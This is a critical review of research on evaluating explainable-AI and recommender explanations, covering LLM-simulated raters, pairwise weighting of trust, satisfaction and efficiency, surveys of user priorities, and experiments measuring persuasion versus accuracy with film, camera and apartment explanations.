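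Corrales and colleagues used a language model to simulate ratings from non-technical users and medical experts. They write that non-technical users rated the explanations slightly higher than the experts did, although nobody from either group took part. The 200 cases don't make up for this, because they vary the patient records and not the people reading the explanations. If the model tends to rate a certain style of prose highly, it will do so in all 200 cases. The researchers call the scores simulated and leave validation with people to future work, but they write in the abstract, without that qualification, that SHAP "attains the highest satisfaction". *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a review of language models as stand-ins for human participants, does not count results as validation if they lack a human benchmark.

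Studies that have a benchmark are more encouraging. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model and on settings such as memory.

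Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, went further, using 14 models and five human studies. They expected the models to rank explanations in the same order as people, but not to give them the same scores. They compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still agree on which of two rooms is warmer. A model will rank two explanations as people do as long as its errors on them differ by less than the gap between their average human scores.

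The results were mostly positive. In one of the five studies, people had rated how much they would want to see a film after reading one of six explanations, and GPT-5's average ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90. In another, health professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models leaned towards the human ranking, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five. Kenny and colleagues note that rankings become fragile when the human averages are close together or the explanations are similar. They want simulated participants to complement user studies, not replace them. None of the five studies used a satisfaction questionnaire, so even the good results are little evidence of whether a model can fill one in.

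The ranking based on the *ProfileXAI* scores is fragile. Suppose real patients would give the SHAP explanations 3.7 and the Anchor explanations 3.9. If the language model overrates SHAP by 0.5, perhaps because it gives richer prose higher scores, and Anchor by only 0.2, its scores will be 4.2 and 4.1, and the explanations that patients like less will rank higher.

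## Surveys of which criteria users value and researchers measure

Users may rate an explanation higher for satisfaction than for persuasiveness, but these ratings do not show which criterion matters more to them. Some researchers have asked users this directly. Others have reviewed the literature and counted which criteria user studies measure, and their counts only partly match what users say they want.

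### Weighing five criteria against each other

Lei and colleagues wanted to know which design principle deserves most of the limited space in an explanation interface. To work this out, they needed weights for their five criteria. They built four web prototypes of their heart-disease chat agent:

- The plain-text version gives a full explanation in ordinary sentences.
- The step-by-step version opens with a short reason and lets users ask for more, in at most two layers.
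- The multi-format version argues separately from the user's symptoms and from her readings, and adds videos and images.
- The adaptive version responds to the user's knowledge and state of mind, for instance by using medical abbreviations and offering comfort.

Nineteen teachers and students, aged 20 to 52, tried the prototypes. None of them had used an explainable AI system before. They then made their judgements using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns pairwise comparisons into weights. For each pair of criteria, participants chose a number from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), or a fraction if the other criterion mattered more. The five criteria required ten comparisons, and comparing the prototypes in pairs under each criterion required another thirty. Lei and colleagues dropped two score sheets because the answers within each were too inconsistent, which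 presumably left 17 participants.

The published answers of one participant, P1, show how the method works. Each cell gives the importance of the row's criterion relative to the column's.

| | Satisf. | Trust | Persuas. | Effic. | Underst. | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1 | 1/5 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.725 | 0.114 |
| Trust | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.825 | 0.442 |
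| Persuasiveness | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.392 | 0.061 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.725 | 0.114 |
| Understandability | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.719 | 0.269 |

To find the weight of trust, multiply the five numbers in its row and take the fifth root, which gives the geometric mean:

(5 × 1 × 4 × 3 × 3)^(1/5) = 180^(1/5) ≈ 2.825

The five geometric means add up to about 6.386, and 2.825 divided by 6.386 is 0.442. This last step, normalisation, makes the weights add up to 1.

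Lei and colleagues report slightly different weights for P1: 0.108 for satisfaction, 0.441 for trust, 0.062 for persuasiveness, 0.112 for efficiency and 0.276 for understandability. They describe the geometric-mean method, but their figures match the principal eigenvector of the table, the other standard way to extract weights from such comparisons. The discrepancy matters little here because it only breaks the tie between satisfaction and efficiency.

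People who compare this many pairs rarely stay consistent. P1 rated trust three times as important as understandability, and understandability three times as important as persuasiveness. Trust should then be nine times as important as persuasiveness, but P1 answered four. The consistency ratio measures how much of this there is. It starts from a number called λmax, which equals the number of criteria if the answers are perfectly consistent and rises as they conflict. For P1 it was 5.4276, so the consistency index is

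C.I. = (5.4276 − 5) / (5 − 1) = 0.1069

Dividing this by 1.12, a standard value for tables of this size, gives the consistency ratio, which Lei and colleagues report as 0.0955. P1 therefore fell just within the usual limit of 0.1.

The next table gives the average results for the whole group. The four prototypes' scores add up to 1 in each row, so a prototype that was no better or worse than the rest would get 0.25.

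| Criterion | Weight | Plain text | Step by step | Multi-format | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.290 | 0.107 | 0.196 | 0.340 | 0.358 |
| Understandability | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.160 | 0.361 | 0.394 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.166 | 0.099 | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| Satisfaction | 0.160 | 0.153 | 0.195 | 0.272 | 0.380 |
| Efficiency | 0.143 | 0.414 | 0.206 | 0.276 | 0.105 |
| Overall | | 0.155 | 0.214 | 0.301 | 0.330 |

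Trust received about twice as much weight as efficiency, and the interviews support its high ranking. One participant said that without enough trust in the system, they would stay sceptical even if everything else worked well. The order of persuasiveness, satisfaction and efficiency is much less certain, because their weights lie within 0.023 of each other and Lei and colleagues give no margins of error. A different 17 people could easily have reversed the order. The weights are also relative, so a low weight for efficiency doesn't mean that people are happy to wait. Persuasiveness, satisfaction and efficiency still account for 47% of the total weight together.

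### What the weights can support

Plain text scored far better than the other prototypes on efficiency but worst on persuasiveness and understandability. The efficiency and understandability scores are hard to reconcile, since efficiency here means the feeling of understanding faster. Participants may have been judging how quickly they could get through the page. Two of them preferred plain text because they considered other formats a waste of time when the text was correct. Nobody timed the participants, so the 0.414 is a score for perceived efficiency only.

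The adaptive version scored highest overall, but its lead over the multi-format version is fragile. Multiplying the published average weights by the published average scores gives 0.324 for the adaptive version and 0.322 for the multi-format one. The printed totals differ from these, perhaps because Lei and colleagues combined each person's answers before averaging. In this calculation, the multi-format version would rank first if the weight of efficiency rose from 0.143 to 0.16 and the other weights shrank in proportion. Lei and colleagues expect efficiency to matter more to people who use a system often. The low rank of plain text is much more robust, since it would rank first only if efficiency had more than 60% of the total weight.

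A more serious problem is that the adaptive version came with a different patient story. In the other three prototypes, the user has just been diagnosed with heart disease. In the adaptive one, she had the disease before, has been healthy for a long time, and now learns that it has come back. The agent reassures her and suggests ways to relieve the disease. Her history gives the agent something to adapt to, but participants were then comparing explanations given to two different patients. They may have liked the adaptation, the sympathy or the richer story. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to use the second patient's story in all four versions.

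All the weights also come from one frightening scenario, in which participants imagined having heart disease. That gave them good reason to put trust first, but they might put speed first when choosing a film. Trust and persuasiveness may overlap too. If participants partly meant "convincing" when they compared trust with other criteria, the weight of 0.166 understates how much they cared about being convinced.

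### Importance ratings from experts and crowd workers

In a broader 2022 survey, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers how important 12 criteria are in different contexts of use. Participants rated each criterion from 1 to 5 and did not have to rank them. The contexts included making a decision with an AI's help, finding out what an AI can do, and auditing it for legal compliance. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis, while the crowd workers considered only an AI that advises on personal investments.

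Most of the crowd workers knew little or nothing about explainable AI, so Liao and colleagues first taught them the criteria with 12 short exercises about film recommendations. Anyone who failed more than half could not continue. The researchers recruited only workers who owned financial assets, and described the participants as relatively comfortable with technology.

Both groups rated faithfulness to how the AI reached its recommendation highest, with averages of 4.38 from crowd workers and 4.30 from experts. Next came whether the explanation reflects how certain the AI is, which crowd workers rated 4.26, and whether it states its own limitations, which they rated 4.25. Crowd workers ranked comprehensibility fifth, at 4.05, and compactness last, at 2.98.

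None of the 12 criteria is satisfaction, persuasiveness or efficiency, so the survey can't confirm or refute the weights from the heart study. Speed appears only in the definition of comprehensibility, which mentions "taking less time to understand". But the survey separates trusting an AI from deciding whether to trust it, which the heart study could not do. Lei and colleagues offered their participants trust as a criterion, and it came first. Liao and colleagues offered properties that help people decide whether to trust an AI, including some that would lower their trust, and people valued those highly. A designer who read only the heart study might try to make users trust the system more, whereas the survey would lead them to tell users when the system is unsure.

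The two studies agree more closely on adapting to the user. Crowd workers rated personalisation 3.88 on average, and experts rated it 3.14. Crowd workers rated personalisation joint first with comprehensibility, at 4.28, when the goal was to find out what an AI can do. These ratings fit the popularity of the adaptive prototype and make it somewhat less likely that the prototype was popular only because of the different patient story.

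Priorities also shifted with the task. Crowd workers rated comprehensibility at 4.28 when they imagined assessing an AI's abilities, but at 3.72 when they imagined auditing it. Experts who explained their ratings often linked comprehensibility to time. One wanted explanations that would fit into a work routine "without losing efficiency", while another cared less about comprehensibility when the user "has time to stop and think". Efficiency may therefore deserve more weight in a tool that people use every day than in one they consult once about their heart.

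Ratings of this kind let people call everything important, and ten of the crowd workers' 12 averages lie between 3.7 and 4.4. The pairwise comparisons in the Analytic Hierarchy Process avoid this problem by forcing a trade-off, but they require a lot of mental arithmetic from people who care equally about two things. Both methods record what people think they would want, and Liao and colleagues warn that these opinions may not reflect how people perceive and use explanations in practice.

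### What 103 laypeople said they wanted

In *Study on Criteria for Explainable AI for Laypeople*, Zylowski presented 103 people in German-speaking countries with a long list of statements. The term "laypeople" fits them only loosely, since 51% worked in IT and at least three-quarters regularly used apps with AI features. Many may still be non-experts in machine learning, but they are hardly typical patients or shoppers.

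Respondents agreed most strongly (4.78 out of 5) that to trust an AI, they must be able to make the decision themselves even when the explanation is plausible. They also wanted to know how certain the AI is (4.39), much as in the survey by Liao and colleagues. They wanted explanations to start coarse and become more detailed on request (4.21), and mostly rejected the idea that good results make explanations unnecessary (2.27).

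Respondents said they would put in more effort when the stakes were higher. For a difficult decision that could cost them a lot of money, they said they would try out many "what if" cases, with an average of 4.27, compared with 1.99 for choosing an evening's film. The same person could therefore find a ten-minute explanation tool suitable for a major financial decision but irritating for a minor choice.

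In their own words, respondents most often described trustworthy explanations as traceable (21 mentions), comprehensible (20) and short (19). They wanted explanations to be plausible (4.24), but six listed manipulation as a mark of explanations they would not trust. A single rating of convincingness would not distinguish plausibility from manipulation. Some respondents added that an explanation must not serve marketing or promote purchases. This is hard to reconcile with research on recommender systems, where persuasiveness can mean getting users to "try or buy".

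The same respondents expected explanations to sway them a great deal. Zylowski described situations in which a person leans one way and a confident AI leans the other. When the person was unsure, 42.7% of respondents said they would follow the AI without an explanation, and 85.4% said they would with one. Even when the person was sure, an explanation raised the share from 15.5% to 54.4%. Zylowski's printed example describes the situation only in general terms, so respondents probably imagined a good explanation. The figures are therefore little evidence of how a particular explanation would affect them.

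When the person and the AI were both unsure but leaned the same way, about three-quarters of respondents would go along with the shared view whether or not they got an explanation. But an explanation raised how good they felt about their decision from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5. Zylowski suggests that this benefit alone could make explanations useful. That is fair if the decision is sound, but someone about to make a mistake would welcome the extra comfort just as much.

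### How rarely researchers ask users at all

Most XAI papers contain no evidence of what users think. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a human evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) included some form of human study.

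The percentage depends on how papers are counted. A paper that tested people but described the test in unusual words would not be among the 253, and a paper can mention interpretability without claiming to help a human reader. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, cite earlier reviews with much higher figures. In one, about a fifth of the papers included an evaluation with users. In another, of 62 studies, 41% lacked one, although users' need for explanations was recognised in nearly all of them. These reviews covered narrower sets of papers, so their figures don't contradict the 0.7%, but even by their counts a large share of the work is not tested on people.

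### Which criteria user studies measure

Three reviews from 2025 looked at studies that involved people. Mangold and colleagues covered 65 user studies from many fields, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues 82 from healthcare, and Zhang and colleagues 100 articles on interactive information systems. The reviews counted different things, so their counts are not directly comparable.

| Criterion | Mangold and colleagues (65 studies) | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues (82 studies) | Zhang and colleagues (100 articles) |
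|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 15 questionnaires on explanations | 11 studies | 10 measurements |
| Persuasiveness | 1 study | 15 studies | Not a category |
| Efficiency | At least 5 studies | 12 studies | Not a category |
| Trust | 28 questionnaires | 31 studies | 4 measurements, of trust in the explanation itself |
| Understanding or understandability | 18 questionnaires | 33 studies | 10 measurements |

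Trust is prominent in the first two columns, as it was in the heart study. Part of its lead in the review by Mangold and colleagues may come from their search, which returned only papers that contained "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement" and would have missed a study of satisfaction that used none of those words. The healthcare review used a broader search and still found trust in almost three times as many studies as satisfaction, so researchers probably do measure trust more often, at least in medicine.

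The surveys differ most on persuasiveness. Mangold and colleagues found it in only one study and left it out of their scheme, which required at least five. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 15 studies, because they coded what each study measured, regardless of the term used. They call this category "explanation power", defined as whether the stated reasons can make the user accept the prediction. Six of these studies measured how far people changed their own prediction after seeing the explanation. Four others recorded how often people agreed with the system, or how their view of its output changed. Healthcare researchers thus measure persuasion fairly often, mostly as behavioural persuasion, but they seldom use the word, so a search for "persuasiveness" would miss much of this evidence.

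Efficiency is also defined inconsistently. Mangold and colleagues define it as the time or effort that users feel they have saved, and classify average decision time under task performance. In healthcare, efficiency means the speed of the task. Eight of the 12 studies that measured it used behavioural data, and one of those also asked people how fast they had been but did not compare their answers with the measured speed. Zhang and colleagues found four measurements of the time people spent on explanations. They treat this time as a sign of engagement and mental effort, so a longer time could be good or bad.

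All 11 healthcare studies used closed questions to measure satisfaction, and only one also discussed it in interviews. That study found that people who are generally easy to satisfy were more satisfied with the explanations. A high average score can therefore reflect the participants as well as the explanations, especially in a small study. About half of the purely quantitative healthcare studies had 16 participants or fewer.

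Researchers often write their own questionnaires. Mangold and colleagues found 15 on explanation satisfaction, only one of which was validated. Of the 28 on trust, 4 were at least partly validated, as were 5 of the 18 on understandability. The reviewers recommend the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as the only validated option for satisfaction with AI explanations. It is a reasonable choice for making studies comparable, though the evidence for its validity is thin. All 65 systems gave explanations, but only 26 studies measured whether users found them useful or satisfying. The other studies could have reported satisfied users even if nobody had read the explanations.

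An earlier review by Kim and colleagues, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in 2024, examined 73 user studies and identified 30 components of a meaningful explanation. According to Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, the review groups these components by the quality of the explanation in its context, its contribution to the interaction between person and AI, and its contribution to their joint performance. The three-level scheme behind the heart study has no counterpart to the last group. Mangold and colleagues, whose own review covers only what researchers chose to measure, report that Kim and colleagues also included qualities that users had wished for.

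### What differs for AI novices

Most of this evidence comes from people without AI expertise. In 56 of the 65 studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, all participants were "AI novices", people with little or no experience with machine learning. The label covers very different people, from users of smart-home devices to doctors and biologists. Participants in 75 of the 82 healthcare studies had formal medical knowledge, and only three studies examined how people who had experienced a health condition dealt with explanations.

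Mangold and colleagues also compared the goals that studies pursue for different users. For novices, they added responsible use, acceptance and user experience to the goals in an earlier framework. For data experts, who use machine learning in analysis or research, they added collaboration with the AI and better performance. This difference may partly explain why researchers so commonly measure satisfaction among non-experts, whom they often treat as an audience that has to accept a system. But non-experts also have tasks they can do well or badly, as when a patient decides whether to see a cardiologist. The evidence for the contrast is limited, since only nine of the studies involved data experts, and Mangold and colleagues caution that goals for one group may matter to the other.

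The widest gap between what people ask for and what researchers measure concerns the AI's certainty. Crowd workers, XAI experts and Zylowski's respondents all rated it near the top, but Liao and colleagues knew of no established method for measuring how well an explanation conveys it. In the healthcare review, 50 of the 82 studies were about supporting decisions, where knowing how sure the AI is should matter most. Only four of the 82 considered certainty in their evaluation, two of them because participants noticed it was missing.

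## Experiments with recommendations in the laboratory and in live services

Experiments can show whether an explanation changed what people chose, and sometimes whether the change benefited them, whereas surveys record what people think of explanations. Researchers first ran such experiments on recommendations of films, books and consumer products, largely because the standard of correctness is the user's own later opinion, which is easy to obtain. Only the viewer can say whether a comedy suits her, for example, and she can do so as soon as she has watched it.

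It is harder to check whether people end up liking what they chose when the choice is something like a house. Tintarev and Masthoff mention a 2001 experiment by Carenini and Moore on arguments for buying a house. Arguments tailored to the buyer's priorities made people more likely to choose a house, but the researchers had no practical way to find out whether the buyers would have liked living there.

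### Three ratings of the same film

Bilgic and Mooney's measure of effectiveness compares a user's rating of a film after reading the explanation (R1) with her rating after watching it (R2). A third rating, from before she sees any explanation (R0), makes it possible to measure persuasion as well:

Persuasion = R1 − R0

Effectiveness gap = R1 − R2

If her ratings are 3, then 4, then 3, persuasion is 1 and the gap is also 1. The explanation raised her expectations by a point and the film did not live up to them. If her ratings are 3, 4 and 4, persuasion is still 1 but the gap is 0, because the explanation told her something true about her own taste. The two measures are connected:

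R1 − R0 = (R2 − R0) + (R1 − R2)

The term R2 − R0 is the distance between her first guess and her eventual opinion, and R1 − R2 is the error that remains after the explanation. In the first case all the persuasion is error (1 = 0 + 1), and in the second none of it is (1 = 1 + 0). A study that doesn't collect R2 cannot distinguish the two cases.

Averaging the gaps can hide errors. If one user's rating goes from 5 to 3 and another's from 2 to 4, their gaps are +2 and −2. The average is a perfect 0, although the explanation misled both users badly. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the gaps without their signs, which gives 2 here, and recommend checking how well the two sets of ratings correlate. In one of their experiments, an explanation that listed a film's features had the best average signed gap of the three explanations tested, at −0.08, but the worst average unsigned gap,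 at 1.78 on a 7-point scale.

The unsigned gap is flawed too, because an explanation so vague that everybody picks the middle of the scale may appear quite accurate. Someone who answers 4 on a 7-point scale can be wrong by at most 3 points, while someone who answers 7 can be wrong by 6. The calculation also omits people who decline to give a rating, although an explanation that leaves them unable to judge has failed.

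In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users minded overestimates more than underestimates, particularly for expensive purchases. This is understandable, since a buyer pays for a camera she overestimates but may never learn what she missed by passing over one she underestimated.

Chen and Pu used a simpler test in 2007 for products that people choose from a catalogue. Users picked the item they would buy, then looked through the whole catalogue and could change their minds. Fewer switches meant that the system had helped them more. Tintarev and Masthoff object that the test measures only whether people found the best item. If explanations moved everyone from a poor camera to a decent one, but a better one was available, the score would not improve.

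### Histograms, keywords and tag clouds

Early research measured only persuasion. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) showed 78 users of the film site MovieLens 21 different explanation interfaces and asked how likely they would be to see the recommended film. A simple bar chart that grouped the ratings of people with similar tastes into good, neutral and bad scored highest, averaging 5.25 out of 7, against about 4.5 for versions with no extra information. Some explanations did worse than none, including a more complex graph of the same kind of data. Mentioning a favourite actor was persuasive on average, but responses varied widely, and Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that actors matter more to some viewers than to others. Participants did not have to watch the film, so the study could not show whether they would like it as much as the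 bar chart led them to expect.

In *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested whether persuasive explanations also help people judge how much they will like an item. By satisfaction they meant satisfaction with the item, which they considered more important in the long run than getting people to accept it. Participants rated a book after seeing an explanation, then rated it again after reading online reviews, because reading the whole book would have taken too long. Explanations based on the ratings of similar users, which include the bar chart that was most persuasive in the 2000 study, promoted books well but were a poor guide to whether people would like them, because they led people to overestimate the books. With a table of keywords from the book's description, the average signed difference between the two ratings was 0.

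*Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds* (Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, 2011) compared that keyword table with two tag clouds. A tag cloud shows words that other users have attached to a film, with the most frequent words in the largest type. The personalised version also coloured words blue if the system predicted the user would like that aspect of the film and red if it predicted she would not. Nineteen people first rated films to build a profile. A few weeks later they rated recommended films from the explanations alone, with the titles hidden, and then again after reading about the films on Wikipedia, Amazon and the Internet Movie Database (IMDb).

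| | Keyword table | Tag cloud | Personalised tag cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to give a rating | 30.7 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the interface (0.5 to 5) | 1.87 | 3.74 | 3.87 |
| Average signed gap | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Correlation between the two ratings | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The tag clouds did better on satisfaction, speed and accuracy, so the criteria need not conflict. Accuracy improved less than the signed gaps suggest, because the gaps were just as widely spread with tag clouds as with keywords. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, the average unsigned gap would be about 0.88 for the keyword table and 0.82 for the personalised cloud. The higher correlations are better evidence that the clouds helped people tell films they would like from films they wouldn't.

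It is also unclear why the tag clouds did better. The keyword table listed words that software had extracted from descriptions, with a number for each, while the clouds used tags that people had chosen. Gedikli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the content from that of the display. Their keyword table did much worse than Bilgic and Mooney's, which they attribute to the switch from books to films.

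The same three researchers extended the comparison to ten explanation types in 2014, in *How should I explain?*. Tag clouds based on the content of films did particularly well on satisfaction and on how transparent the system seemed, even though they took more mental effort. Lubos, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Concentrating on the Impact*, conclude from this study that designers should not always aim for maximum speed, because users are willing to spend time on an explanation that helps them choose well. The most satisfying interfaces in the smaller study had also been the fastest, but satisfaction with tag clouds evidently doesn't depend on saving effort.

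### Personalised explanations that pleased more and informed less

Tintarev and Masthoff expected that explanations tailored to the user's interests would please people more and help them judge items better. They tested this in four experiments with university staff and students. Participants first said which features mattered to them, such as actors or directors, and which ones they liked. The researchers then picked items at random rather than with a recommendation algorithm, to test whether explanations also help people recognise items they will dislike.

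The experiments used three kinds of explanation. For films, the baseline gave a fact such as the film's place in IMDb's top 100. A feature-based explanation stated the genre and one other feature, such as the director. A personalised explanation used the feature the user cared about most and related the genre to her tastes, even when this counted against the film. For cameras, the baseline was a bar chart of customer reviews, and the other two kinds of explanation each listed three features.

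In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews instead of trying the item. In the last, they watched short films of 3 to 30 minutes, including *The Wrong Trousers* and several cartoons. The table gives the average unsigned gap (lower is better) and satisfaction with the explanation (higher is better), both on 7-point scales.

| Experiment | Gap: baseline | Gap: features | Gap: personalised | Satisfaction: baseline | Satisfaction: features | Satisfaction: personalised |
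|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films again, 33 people | – | 0.96 | 1.33 | – | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras, 47 people | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, 48 people | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

(The second experiment has no baseline figures because too many people in that group clicked through or declined to rate the films.)

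The conflict between satisfaction and effectiveness was clearest in the camera experiment. People liked personalised explanations significantly more than the standard list of features, but judged the cameras significantly less accurately with them. They also felt better able to judge, with only 1.6% declining to rate a camera after a personalised explanation, compared with 16.7% after the standard one. The standard explanation led to more accurate judgments even though it always gave the price, brand and type of camera, a combination that only 8% had picked as their own top three.

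Tintarev and Masthoff offer some reasons. A viewer who learns that her favourite actor is in a film may expect to love it and then find that he has a minor role. Strong expectations also leave more room for error, so the measure itself may disadvantage personalised explanations. The Amazon reviews are another complication, because 326 of the 370 customer ratings for the cameras were good, and an explanation could score well just by making people as optimistic as the reviewers.

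The last experiment removed that complication, and the pattern changed. When people watched the films, the two feature-based explanations had nearly the same gap, 1.69 and 1.78. People no longer preferred the personalised ones, apparently because they did not recognise the actors, many of whom only voiced cartoon characters. The dull baseline had the smallest gap and the lowest satisfaction. But people could not rate a film from it 28.9% of the time, and the ratings they did give clustered around the middle of the scale, which makes the gap misleadingly small.

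Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was "in most cases clearly detrimental to effectiveness", but their results don't support so strong a claim. The difference between personalised and standard features was statistically significant only for cameras. It was a trend in the two experiments with film reviews and disappeared when people watched films. The results do show that a more satisfying explanation need not be more accurate, and they give little reason to expect that tailoring will improve decisions.

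The short-film experiment is also one of the few that come close to collecting all three ratings, since participants were asked to rate each film from its title before they saw an explanation. They declined to rate 35.6% of the time when they had only the title and 15.9% of the time after an explanation, so even a sentence or two helped people form a view. With personalised explanations, the average rating rose from 3.86 for the title to 4.31 after the explanation and 4.93 after the film. The explanations therefore moved the average towards the rating people gave after watching, but not far enough. These averages exclude cases where people declined to rate, so they don't cover exactly the same people and films.

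### Faster, more satisfying and possibly oversold

Few experiments have measured speed, satisfaction and the effectiveness gap together. Lubos and colleagues measured all three for what they call consequence-based explanations, which describe what a choice will do for the user. A standard explanation of a recipe might list its nutrients. A motivating explanation is that the meal will help the user lose weight, and an avoiding one is that it will not interfere with that aim.

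The 114 participants, on average 26 years old, imagined choosing either a recipe for that day or an apartment for the next few years. They first saw only an explanation and rated how likely they would be to choose the item. Later they rated the same item from a full description, without being told it was the same one. The gap is the first rating minus the second, with both ratings on a 5-point scale.

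| Item and explanation | Average time | Signed gap | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment, motivating | 132.9 seconds | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Apartment, avoiding | 125.7 seconds | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Apartment, standard | 173.1 seconds | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Recipe, motivating | 130.5 seconds | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Recipe, avoiding | 138.8 seconds | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| Recipe, standard | 147.5 seconds | −0.6 | 3.3 |

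Motivating explanations of apartments did well on every user-experience criterion. People decided 40 seconds faster than with standard explanations, were more satisfied, and were somewhat more inclined to take the apartment than the full description justified. A designer who looked only at time and satisfaction would choose these explanations without noticing that they oversell the apartment. Users mind overselling most in expensive decisions like this one.

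Each row of the table covers only about 19 people, so the pattern is only suggestive. For apartments, none of the differences in time was statistically significant. For recipes, participants were significantly faster with motivating explanations than with either alternative, even though consequence-based texts were generally longer than standard ones. The times are puzzling because even the longest explanation, at 749 characters, takes well under a minute to read. They probably also include time participants spent answering other questions.

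Lubos and colleagues call all the explanations effective because the average gaps were close to zero, but they report only signed gaps, and positive and negative gaps can cancel out in an average. The full description is also a weak substitute for living in the apartment. It can reveal that an explanation left out the rent, but not that the neighbours are noisy. Nobody could have lived in these apartments, because the researchers invented them and used advertisements written by ChatGPT.

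### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these older experiments came from templates, which can insert the name of a favourite actor but not much more. A language model can write a different paragraph for every user. In a 2024 study by Lubos and colleagues, summarised in the review *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 97 people clearly preferred explanations by Llama 2 to simpler ones. They liked the detail, creativity and background information, though the more complex explanations were sometimes unclear. These opinions of the text don't show whether it helped anyone choose.

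A much larger experiment has since tested whether such texts make people want to watch a film. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, recruited participants in the United States through an online panel. Of the 1,401 who finished the survey, the researchers kept 759. They excluded people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering at random or answered implausibly fast. The average age was 53. (An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, describes the same participants and reports the same averages with slightly fewer ratings, so it is not a second experiment.)

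Participants looked through a list of popular films and ticked ones they had seen. The system then offered related films recommended by GPT-4 Turbo, skipping any they had already seen. Each person was randomly assigned to receive no explanation, a generic explanation of up to 100 words about the film, or a contextualised explanation of similar length that linked the film to ones they had seen. Participants could rate up to ten films and gave 2,740 sets of ratings in total.

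The questionnaire used seven-point scales, and most of its statements came from Balog and Radlinski. Feng and colleagues averaged the answers into three scores: "cognitive" (transparency, trust and scrutability), "affective" (persuasiveness and satisfaction) and "utilitarian" (effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness). A separate question measured willingness to watch the film. The last column below gives a regression estimate of how much contextualised explanations raised each score compared with no explanation, with the standard error in brackets. The regression accounts for several ratings by the same person and for differences in age, film habits and similar characteristics.

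| Score | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised | Adjusted effect of contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 | 0.42 (0.10) |
| Affective | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 | 0.17 (0.10) |
| Utilitarian | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 | 0.17 (0.10) |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 | 0.28 (0.13) |

Contextualised explanations had the highest average on every score. Feng and colleagues report that all four advantages over no explanation were statistically significant. But their tests appear to treat every rating as independent, so someone who rates ten films generously counts ten times. In the regression, which corrects for this, only the effects on the cognitive score and on willingness to watch remain significant. Feng and colleagues write in the abstract that contextualised explanations also serve users' affective needs better, but the evidence for this is weak.

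The results are less informative about the three user-experience criteria than the size of the study would suggest. Persuasiveness and satisfaction share a score, so a rise in that score could reflect a change in only one of them. Perceived efficiency is part of the utilitarian score, where the differences were smallest, and Feng and colleagues report no decision times. The clearest evidence of persuasion comes from the separate question about willingness to watch, but that question concerns the film more than the text.

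Generic explanations left all three combined scores about where they were without any explanation. People were also slightly less willing to watch the film, although this drop is not significant in the regression. The lack of improvement may be partly because the group without explanations still had some information. The model was instructed to write a short plot summary along with each explanation, and this group was presumably rating that summary when it answered questions about "the text". If so, the experiment shows that adding another hundred words to a plot summary makes little difference, not that people can do without any information.

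Tone may also have affected the results. One of the two generic explanations printed in the paper describes *Interstellar* as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the contextualised version for the same film compares it to *Inception* and *Gladiator* in a much more sober style. If these examples are typical, the groups saw explanations that differed in style as well as content, and the playful style may not have suited participants with an average age of 53. A cleaner comparison would keep the style fixed and add only the references to earlier films.

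Two further conclusions in the paper go beyond the analysis. Feng and colleagues write that people who already find recommender systems useful gain most from explanations. Their regression shows that such people gave higher ratings across conditions, but it does not test whether explanations made a bigger difference to them. They also conclude that more references to earlier films improve people's impressions, but the regression estimates this effect across all three groups, including the two whose texts mentioned no earlier films. People with a longer history in this experiment had seen more of the films the system suggested, and may like popular films more.

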